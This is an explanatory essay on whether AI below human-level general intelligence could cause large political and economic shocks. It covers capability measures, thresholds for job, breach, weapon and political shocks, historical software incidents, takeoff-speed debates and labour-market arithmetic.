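# Whether AI below human-level general intelligence could cause large political and economic shocks

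## How to tell whether a system is below human level and a shock is large

Much of the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that could do nearly any mental task a person can. A system could fall well short of that and still put people out of work, break into computers, help someone design a weapon or sway an election. Whether it could do so on a scale that disrupts a whole country is mostly a question of evidence, but it also depends on how "below human level" and "large" are defined, because both terms are vague enough to support either answer.

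An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which a developer sets by training the model on data. Given text or an image, it computes an output. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic makes the Claude models. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, such as a web browser, that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so the developers can refuse requests or close accounts. An open-weight model has parameters that its developer has published, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter it, and nobody can recall the published copies.

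General intelligence means the ability to learn and do the wide range of mental tasks that people can, including unfamiliar ones. An AI system is below human level if it falls short of ordinary people on a substantial part of that range, even if it beats experts on some of it. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so one number can summarise a person's ability fairly well. There is no such scale for AI systems because their abilities are uneven (often called "jagged"), and the same system may be far above people at some tasks and far below them at others. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) therefore differ. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several, including one that requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's and another that requires a system to be better than the smartest humans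 at every cognitive skill. A system could easily meet only one of these definitions.

### Breadth, length and learning

The most direct way to tell whether a system is below human level is to count how many kinds of task it can do, and how well. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems on performance (how they compare with people at a given task) and generality (the range of tasks on which they reach that standard). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the grades in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is a narrow Virtuoso. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel judge that the systems of about 2024 reached only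 "Emerging AGI", the grade below Competent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead reports that the framework rates much the same systems as "Competent" narrow AI, with no genuine AGI at any level, so the framework does not clearly settle which systems count as AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also object that it has only two settings for generality, narrow and general. They propose five, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria.

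In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) drew on the tests psychologists give to people to score AI systems on ten broad abilities, each weighted 10%. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on a century of statistical work on test scores. A system must match a well-educated adult on all ten to score 100%, and only a system that does so counts as AGI.

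| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
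| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zero for storing memories matters more than its one-tenth weight in the total suggests, because a system that cannot retain what it learns has to be told everything again in each session. Users get round this by giving the model long records of earlier work, which Hendrycks and colleagues call inefficient and, for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context, inadequate. A system could score 90% on their scale and still be unable to store memories, so they advise publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. They also acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. The scores date from October 2025, about a year before the systems that now matter most. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) points out that tests of this kind also leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

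METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something narrower that is easier to follow over time, namely how long a task can get before an agent starts to fail at it. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human task duration at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

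P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. At t = h the formula gives one half. The horizon for 80% success is h × 4^(−1/β), so if β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

The time horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long it can run unattended. The professionals METR hires come to each task without background, like a new employee, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of an experienced worker's job. Success also varies between tasks near the horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

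The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks in January, most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

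By May 2026 the best systems were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

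Data from inside AI companies also suggest that the length of task an AI can complete on a benchmark is a poor guide to what an employer or an attacker can rely on it to do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Agents succeeded without help at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that the tasks agents could complete with 80% reliability were only about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are more than thirty times higher. Naam says some of that gap was predictable, because an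 expert who knows the project may work up to ten times faster than the professionals METR hired.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which a system can gain from enough training data without any general ability to reason. A fair test of learning would therefore use tasks the system has never seen. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts the system into unfamiliar interactive environments. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation's results, the best of the leading models scored 0.50% at the release, and by September GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's new flagship, had reached 62.7%.

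That 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and is the score to compare with other models' scores. On the same day, the same Astra model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. An ability can therefore depend on both the model and its software, so someone who tests only the bare model may underestimate what an agent can do.

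### Whether the newest systems already qualify

OpenAI describes ARC-AGI-3 as saturated. The foundation that runs the test says it is not claiming that OpenAI's Astra is AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, long-standing critic of the field and contributor to *A Definition of AGI*, disputed in September that Astra is AGI. By late November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Noam Brown, one of its researchers, said that the model surpasses top human intelligence in some domains. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz granted that it solves extremely hard problems but found it bad at working out what the user wanted. Both can be right, because Brown's claim concerns only some domains, and a model with uneven abilities would be expected to prompt both reports.

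The case for calling these systems generally intelligent is stronger than it was a year ago, because the most obvious evidence that they could not handle novelty has largely gone. But they still fail at open-ended judgement, and their success varies widely across kinds of research task. On the definition above, these weaknesses keep the systems of late 2026 below human level, though I would not call the margin comfortable. Someone who defines AGI by performance on well-specified tasks could reasonably disagree.

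Researchers can study shocks without first settling whether every new model has reached human-level general intelligence. For each event, they can name the system involved, with its date, and state what it still could not do. Readers can check a description like "GPT-5, which could not store new memories", but not a label like "pre-AGI AI". Recording these limits also guards against deciding after a disaster that the system responsible must have been generally intelligent, which would make the claim that weaker AI cannot cause disasters true by definition. If nobody can identify the system, the event is weak evidence either way.

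### Judging AI by its effects

Some researchers define the AI that matters by its effects on the world instead of by whether it reaches human level. A technology can have large effects without being intelligent, as nuclear weapons did when they permanently changed war between great powers. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the term "transformative AI" for future AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer such a term because "human-level AI" is poorly defined and does not necessarily capture what matters for society.

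Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone divide transformative AI into three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and radically transformative AI would change life as much as the industrial revolution did. At every level the change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that to transform a society, a general technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions.

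If AI is defined by its effects, nobody can be sure a system is transformative until those effects arrive. A transformation is also different from a shock. Electricity transformed daily life over decades, while the jump in US unemployment in spring 2020 was sudden, enormous and mostly reversed within two years. A large shock is a sudden harm or disruption that passes a size threshold for its kind, whether or not it lasts.

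### How large is large

No agreed thresholds exist, so the ones below are proposals. Each is close to the size of an event that most people would already recognise as a national shock.

| Kind of shock | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment rises by five percentage points within two years |
| Breaches | One campaign, or a wave using shared methods, costs $10 billion, or stops an essential service for a million people for three days |
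| Weapons | One attack kills or seriously injures a hundred people |
| Politics | A national outcome changes, or a government takes emergency measures |

A shock to jobs is large if it is comparable to the recession of 2007–09, when US unemployment rose from 5% to 10%. Unemployment rose much faster in early 2020, from 3.5% to 14.8% in two months, but a threshold that high would exclude the 2007–09 recession, the worst in the half-century before 2020. A threshold of two points would count fairly ordinary downturns as large shocks. The time limit matters too, because a five-point rise over fifteen years, though serious, would leave time to retrain people and change the law. Unemployment figures omit people who give up looking for work, so a comparable fall in the share of adults with jobs should also count.

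NotPetya, a destructive piece of malware that spread in 2017, is usually estimated to have caused $10 billion in damage worldwide. That is small relative to the US economy, but the losses from a breach fall on particular companies, ports and hospitals within days. Stopped services count separately because some of them, such as a closed emergency department, may matter a great deal even when the financial loss is small. Ordinary cybercrime already costs billions of dollars every year, so only losses above the existing trend should count towards a wave of attacks.

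The threshold for weapons is the most debatable. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. That falls below the threshold, even though the letters frightened the country and closed a Senate office building for months. A lower threshold would include them, but it would also include many attacks that had no national effect.

In politics, the margin of a vote is a better guide to whether anything changed than the number of fake videos or the size of an effect in an experiment, which are weak evidence on their own. In a two-way vote with 100 million ballots and a margin of one percentage point, reversing the result takes a little over 500,000 people switching sides. Emergency measures, such as annulling an election or imposing a curfew, should also count toward the threshold for a large shock, because they disrupt a country even when the vote would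 have come out the same. They can also be an overreaction or a pretext.

In every row, the threshold applies only to the part of the change that AI caused. If unemployment rises by six points and AI accounts for one of them, the country has had a large shock, but AI's one point is too small to count as a large AI shock.

### From ability to shock

A capable system causes a large shock only if five conditions are met. First, the system must be able to do the task reliably enough. Most benchmarks, including the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, measure only this condition. Second, someone who would use that ability must have access to it, through a company's service, a theft or an open-weight model. Third, a firm must reorganise work around the system, or an attacker must choose it over older methods. Fourth, something large enough must be exposed, such as a few million similar jobs,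 a piece of software that thousands of hospitals run, or an evenly divided electorate. Fifth, defences must fail. These include software repairs, vaccines, new jobs for displaced workers and voters' scepticism.

The shock happens only if all five links hold. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that narrow expertise in a dangerous domain is enough to cause disaster. That is plausible as a claim about the first link, but the other four still have to hold. Multiplying the probability of each link, given that the earlier ones hold, gives a rough probability for the shock. Five links at 70% each give about 17%, and at 90% each about 59%, so moderate doubt about every link means considerable doubt about the shock.

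Multiplying the probabilities of the links as if they were independent can give the wrong answer. For example, publishing a capable model's parameters widens access and probably increases use. It may also weaken defence, because the developer can no longer block a user it has caught. Repeated attempts also make a success more likely. If a hundred attackers try independently and the chain has a 1% chance of holding each time, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

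## How to test the argument that shocks come before human-level AI

The usual argument that AI could cause large shocks before it reaches human level has three premises:

1. Doing great harm in an area, or doing its most valuable work, takes skill in that area only.
2. AI systems gain skills unevenly, so some will be expert in a dangerous or valuable area while they are still weak elsewhere.
3. Software runs fast and cheaply, and anyone who has it can copy it, so one expert system can do the work of many experts.

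If all three are true, a system can do large-scale damage while still below human level. But shocks will come first only if enough time also passes between the first dangerous system and the first human-level one for someone to use the dangerous system and for defences to fail. Much of the disagreement is about how long that interval will be and what will happen during it.

### Software that did great harm without intelligence

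Programs with no general ability have already done a lot of damage. On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer through flaws in common Unix software and through weak passwords. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive response, so he had the program install itself one time in seven even when a machine reported having a copy. Copies piled up until the machines could do little besides run them.

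According to US market regulators, the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 began when a mutual fund company set an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a pace tied to recent trading volume, with no limit on price. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade in fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the company's program sold faster. Prices collapsed until an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and then they recovered. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with contributing to the crash through fake orders, so the selling program may be only part of the explanation.

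The $10 billion threshold for breaches comes from NotPetya, malware that began as an attack on Ukraine in June 2017. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attackers hid the malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it then spread by itself through company networks and scrambled data beyond recovery. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

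On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update by mistake. Its product runs deep inside the Windows operating system to catch malware, so an error in it can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed. People had to restart and repair many of them by hand.

| Event | Duration | Scale | Estimated cost |
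|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Days | About 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet | $100,000 to $10 million |
| Flash crash, 2010 | About half an hour | Roughly $1 trillion of share value, briefly | No reliable total; most of the fall reversed the same afternoon |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Hours to spread, weeks to repair | Companies in more than 60 countries | $10 billion |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 78 minutes to spread, days to repair | 8.5 million computers | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft |

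In all four cases, a program reached many machines or trades that reacted in the same way, and it acted faster than people could respond. The programs did not need intelligence at the moment of harm, but people had supplied plenty of it beforehand. Morris knew Unix well, a state's hackers built NotPetya, and CrowdStrike had spent years winning the customers whose computers it crashed. AI could make such events more common by supplying that skill to people who lack it, or by letting skilled people attempt more. We cannot estimate how much more common from these four cases, because we remember them for going wrong, and a great many other worms and routine updates did little harm.

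Only NotPetya clearly reaches the $10 billion threshold, though the CrowdStrike failure may too, depending on what smaller firms and foreign ones lost. The precedents are also a poor guide to unemployment or elections, because millions of computers run identical software, whereas employers and voters differ from one another and take time to react.

### Where one skill is enough

A harmful task usually takes several skills, so the first premise holds only if a person or the surroundings supply the ones the AI lacks. Transformer, for example, imagines a malicious expert using a powerful biological model to develop a new weapon. The model can be narrow because the expert does everything else. Transformer also mentions translators, whose job market AI has upended through its language abilities alone. But translation is unusual because it depends so heavily on one skill. A nurse or a building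 manager needs several, some of them physical.

Even superhuman skill in a dangerous area does not always lead to disaster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss fuzzers in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A fuzzer is a program that feeds unusual inputs to other software until something breaks. Fuzzers have been far better than people at detecting flaws for years, and anyone can download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. This is a good counterexample to the simplest form of the argument. It is less reassuring about newer AI, because a person usually still has to work out how to exploit the flaw a fuzzer finds.

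Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, can do both. It found thousands of serious software flaws without human direction, some in decades-old code, according to the University of Maryland's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*. This strongly supports the second premise, that AI can become expert in a dangerous area while it still has large gaps elsewhere. But Mythos is a general-purpose language model, and *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat, but it doesn’t rewrite the rules* (2026) describes its skill at finding and exploiting flaws as unintended. It is also well above mediocre in many areas, whereas Transformer had expected the first society-wide risks to come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else".

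If dangerous skills tend to arrive with broad improvement, a developer cannot avoid them just by declining to build a hacking tool. The interval between the first dangerous system and the first human-level one may also be shorter than the word "narrow" implies. The more closely abilities improve together, the less time there is for a system below human level to cause a shock, and if they all improved at exactly the same rate, there would be no interval at all.

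*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a human expert, who takes years to train, with an AI system that its owner can copy for the price of computing power and run day and night. The difference is real, but a thousand copies need a thousand times the computing power of one, and someone has to pay for it. Copies also share the same weaknesses, so one software fix may stop all of them at once.

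Copies of an unreliable AI agent are more useful to an attacker than to most employers. Suppose the agent succeeds at a task a quarter of the time. An attacker who runs it against 1,000 similar targets gets about 250 successes and can ignore the failures. An employer who has it process 1,000 invoices gets about 750 with errors and has to pay somebody to find them.

### Whether weaker systems will have large effects first

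Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that weaker AI systems will have transformed the world before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. Specifically, he predicted that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so, so he was predicting enormous economic effects from systems weaker than the most powerful ones.

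He reasons that developers try to make AI as useful as possible at every stage. If a company can raise some sum to train a system that could take over the world, somebody could have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on a less capable system that would still transform it. AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, disputed this in 2021 debates with Christiano and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He agreed that every powerful system has slightly weaker predecessors, but denied that a predecessor with 95% of the technology must have close to 95% of the effect. His clearest example is a nuclear reactor, where a small change in design can determine whether the reaction dies out or grows. After 10,000 generations, a reaction in which each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on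 average has shrunk to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size, while one in which each produces 1.001 has grown about 22,000-fold.

Yudkowsky's other main example was chimpanzees, which have most of the brain machinery humans have but have never built anything like a reactor. Christiano had already answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so AI's usefulness should grow more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still proves that a small change to a design can produce a much more general mind. Both points can be right, because developers aiming for steady gains in usefulness might still find such a change by accident.

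Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI could speed up the economy much, because law and bureaucracy limit how fast it can grow. He pointed out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so faster design would barely shorten the wait for one. Carl Shulman disagreed in *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*. He went through US output industry by industry and saw opportunities for large-scale automation despite regulation.

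In 2023 Christiano proposed revenue as an ongoing test. He guessed that large general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion that year and were on track for $10 billion within two or three more years. The industry's revenue has since gone well past $10 billion. This is weak evidence for his view, because people who expect a sudden jump can also expect earlier AI to be commercially useful.

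The dispute matters less for shocks of the size considered here. A $10 billion breach is less than 0.01% of annual world output, so several could happen even if Yudkowsky is entirely right that growth will stay on trend until the end. He also did not rule out huge effects from shallower systems, but thought they were not inevitable.

Even a gradual path could leave little time. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. If employers adopted AI at close to that pace, unemployment could easily rise by five percentage points within two years, and the rise could begin while AI was still below human level. But Davidson's figures describe what AI can do, and employers may take much longer to use it.

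The economist Samuel Hammond argues that social upheaval will come before superintelligence. In *The Order of AI Risks Matters* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), he warns of state collapse as thousands of years of economic history are compressed into months. His main mechanism is AI that outperforms every human expert and that companies copy into billions of workers. In the standard model he uses, doubling both labour and capital doubles output, but he accepts that capital will limit growth. If labour earns 60% of income, about the US share, ten times as many workers with the same capital produce only about four times as much (10^0.6).

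Most of Hammond's case is about AI that beats every expert, which is a later stage than AI below human level. He adds that AI need not surpass human level to start overwhelming institutions, but he gives no separate mechanism for that. His essay is therefore better support for shocks before superintelligence than for shocks before human-level AI.

Ngo surveyed the risks from narrow AI in 2021 and found several of them manageable. He thought inequality would probably not be catastrophic under the rule of law, because poorer citizens could vote for redistribution. If AI products became as addictive as heroin, he expected a large public health problem but not a catastrophe, since many people avoid heroin because they know what it does. He was more worried that AI could help a small elite hold power permanently or make war between great powers more likely. He also considered manipulation of whole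 populations and of chosen individuals.

Ngo thought ordinary precautions would deal with the danger of a single bug disabling a service everyone depends on. The CrowdStrike failure three years later suggests he was partly right. Engineers repaired most of the damage within days, but ordinary precautions had not stopped one company's mistake from grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Ngo called his survey speculative, and he was asking what could harm humanity's long-term future. A disaster that doesn't threaten that future can still be a large shock to the country it hits.

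### Slow adoption and the last tenth of a job

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case against sudden economic effects in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, adoption by users, and the wider changes to firms and laws that follow. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades too.

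Having access to AI is different from using it much. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are now old, and use has grown. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a new model that breaks records is no evidence against this view. Evidence against it would have to come from firms reorganising quickly.

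In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens rightly objects that effects that start gradually need not stay gradual. AI might help a manager reorganise an office, whereas electricity could not help a factory owner redesign a factory. That difference would weaken electricity as a precedent, but so far it is only a possibility.

A related objection concerns bottlenecks within a single job. Suppose AI does 90% of the work at no cost, and the last 10% still takes a person as long as before. A worker who needed ten hours for a task now needs one, so output per worker rises at most tenfold, however good the AI becomes at its own part. In general,

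maximum gain = 1 / (1 − a + c)

where a is the share of the work that AI does and c is the time people spend checking it, as a share of the original time. If checking takes 15% of the original time, the gain falls from tenfold to fourfold. The person remains necessary in both cases.

Many people can lose their jobs even if the work still requires a person. If 100 people did the work before and productivity rises tenfold, ten can now produce the same amount. Lower prices may lead customers to buy more, but if demand triples, the firm still needs only 30 people. Demand would have to rise tenfold to keep all 100. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that AI does not yet do, including tasks that do not exist today. Whether this prevents a shock depends on how quickly new work replaces the old. They also argue that adoption will be slow, which would give people more time to move.

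Delays of this kind slow attackers much less, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Someone breaking into a hospital's network does not have to retrain staff or persuade a regulator. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom they were replying, accepts their view of the labour market but still thinks the risks of misuse may justify extraordinary government action. These positions are consistent, because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse depends on whether new abilities help attackers more than defenders, and has little to do with slow adoption.

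How much a bottleneck limits attackers depends on whether they can do the work that AI can't. If AI does nine-tenths of the work and a skilled person does the rest, that person can attempt up to ten times as many attacks, which is still a serious danger. If the attacker can't do the last tenth, perhaps because it takes laboratory experience, AI's help with the rest achieves nothing.

Narayanan and Kapoor think society can manage the risk of computer attacks by strengthening its defences, as it did after the early internet worms. They also admit that those worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies remain poorly defended, and they adopt new defences slowly because they have to buy, test and install them, while an attacker can start using a new tool the same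 day.

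## How to estimate how much unemployment AI could cause

Employers adopt AI more slowly than attackers do, and they can use it to produce more with the same staff instead of cutting jobs. An estimate of unemployment therefore has to account for which tasks AI could do, how many of those tasks employers will hand over, how many fewer workers they will then need, and how quickly the people who lose work will find more. Most of the well-known figures cover only the tasks AI could do.

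### How automation can raise or lower employment

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks that firms assign to either workers or machines. Automation moves some tasks from workers to machines (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so firms sell more and need more workers for the remaining tasks. Firms also create new tasks that people do better than machines, which brings some work back. Automation always reduces the share of income that goes to workers, but total demand for labour can rise or fall.

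The arithmetic is simple, because the total that employers pay in wages equals output multiplied by labour's share of it:

wage bill = output × labour share

Suppose automation cuts labour's share of income from 60% to 54%. The wage bill falls by 5.5% if output grows by 5%, but rises by 0.8% if output grows by 12%. If wages per worker don't change, employment changes by the same percentages.

Mediocre AI can be worse for workers than excellent AI, because a system that does a job only slightly more cheaply than a person still displaces that person but adds little to output. Carvalho (2025) calls this "so-so automation" in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, borrowing the term from Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. In 2023, Acemoglu and Johnson thought AI was more likely to lower many people's wages than to cause mass joblessness, though they were judging much weaker systems than today's.

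The model works differently if AI and robots can replace people in every task, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) assumes, because machines could then take any new tasks too. With AI below human level, people keep an advantage in some tasks, so new work can still offset some of the job losses.

But new work may not replace enough of the lost jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. The AI boom is creating some work. According to The Straits Times' *US likely added a solid 90,000 jobs in November* (2026), US factories added 101,000 jobs and construction firms 95,000 in the first ten months of 2026, partly because of data centres. Those jobs are little use to a displaced paralegal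 who lacks the skills for them, and some will end when construction is finished.

### What exposure studies measure

A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. For the most famous estimate of this kind, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne had experts label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then used a statistical model to extend the labels to 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, originality and social skill each one needs. They estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations with at least a 70% probability of being automatable, perhaps within a decade or two. They did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate.

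Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated 9% in 2016, using the same 70% cut-off. They used a survey of individual workers in 21 countries, which showed that people with the same job title often do quite different tasks. Many people in supposedly automatable occupations spend part of their time on tasks machines did badly, such as dealing with customers. Most of the gap between 47% and 9% therefore comes from whether one rates whole occupations or the tasks individual workers do.

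US employment has grown from about 144 million in 2013 to more than 163 million. This refutes the many people who read Frey and Osborne's 47% as a forecast of employment, though Frey and Osborne themselves made no such forecast. Their list of safe abilities is also out of date, since they counted originality among the main obstacles to automation and language models now do a good deal of creative and analytical work.

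The standard measure of exposure to AI comes from the 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. It counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering its quality. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the method, reports that 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half. The review also describes an attempt to repeat the ratings with three newer models, in which average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Economists still use the 2023 scores in 2026, even though the model used to produce them is long out of date.

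*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) provides probably the best current replacement. Seven open-weight models rated 18,796 combinations of occupation and task, using recent news, research and descriptions of working conditions. Each model had to split a task into parts and rate it by the part that takes the most time. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. The researchers then weighted the models' ratings to match records of how people use Anthropic's Claude.

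Their most useful finding concerns a choice in the formula. A task scores 1 if a general AI system could halve the time by itself, and 0 if AI can't help that much. If AI would need extra software or image understanding first, the task scores δ, which the 2023 study set at one half. Changing δ changes the number of US workers in jobs with a score above 0.5:

| Credit for tasks that need more than a general AI system (δ) | 2023 scores | Calibrated 2026 index |
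|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half (0.5) | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full (1) | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Mouchel and colleagues point out that the right value of δ can't be determined from data, because it depends on how much future software one wants to count as present exposure. A low value makes sense for a forecast of the next two years if firms have yet to buy and install that software.

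Usage data avoid some of this guesswork. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) proposes "observed exposure", a measure that counts a task only if people use Claude for it often enough at work, and gives more weight to automating the task than to assisting a person with it. In theory, AI could speed up 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, but observed use covers only 33%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*.

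Even that record misses work people do with other companies' models, and it still relies on the 2023 scores to decide which tasks can count. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that this kind of hybrid score is not independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

Acemoglu took the calculation a step further in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started with the roughly 20% of US work that is exposed to AI and assumed that employers would find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. He multiplied this by an average cost saving of about 14% to get a productivity gain of around 0.7% over the decade. Most of that decade is still ahead, so nobody can yet say whether he was right. His 23% came from a study of computer vision and his cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, so the estimate is a weak guide to the effects of the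 AI agents of 2026. But he was right to account for profitability, because employers don't automate every task they can.

### From lost jobs to an unemployment rate

None of these studies says how many people would be unemployed, because that also depends on how quickly they find work. The simplest model of the labour market has a fixed number of people who either have a job or are looking for one. Each month a share s of the employed become unemployed and a share f of the unemployed find work. Unemployment stops changing when the two flows are equal, which happens at

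u = s / (s + f)

If 25% of unemployed people find work each month, a steady unemployment rate of 4.1% implies that about 1.07% of workers lose their jobs each month. For unemployment to settle at 10%, its peak after the 2007–09 recession, that share would have to rise to about 2.8%. With 163 million people in work, this means roughly 2.8 million extra job losses every month. Unemployment would also settle at 10% if the rate of job loss stayed the same but the share of unemployed people finding work each month fell to about 9.6%.

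Actual figures can replace these round numbers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026), 1.56 million of the 163.2 million people who had jobs in September were unemployed in October, and 1.87 million of the 7.1 million people who were unemployed in September had found work.

| | Round numbers | October 2026 |
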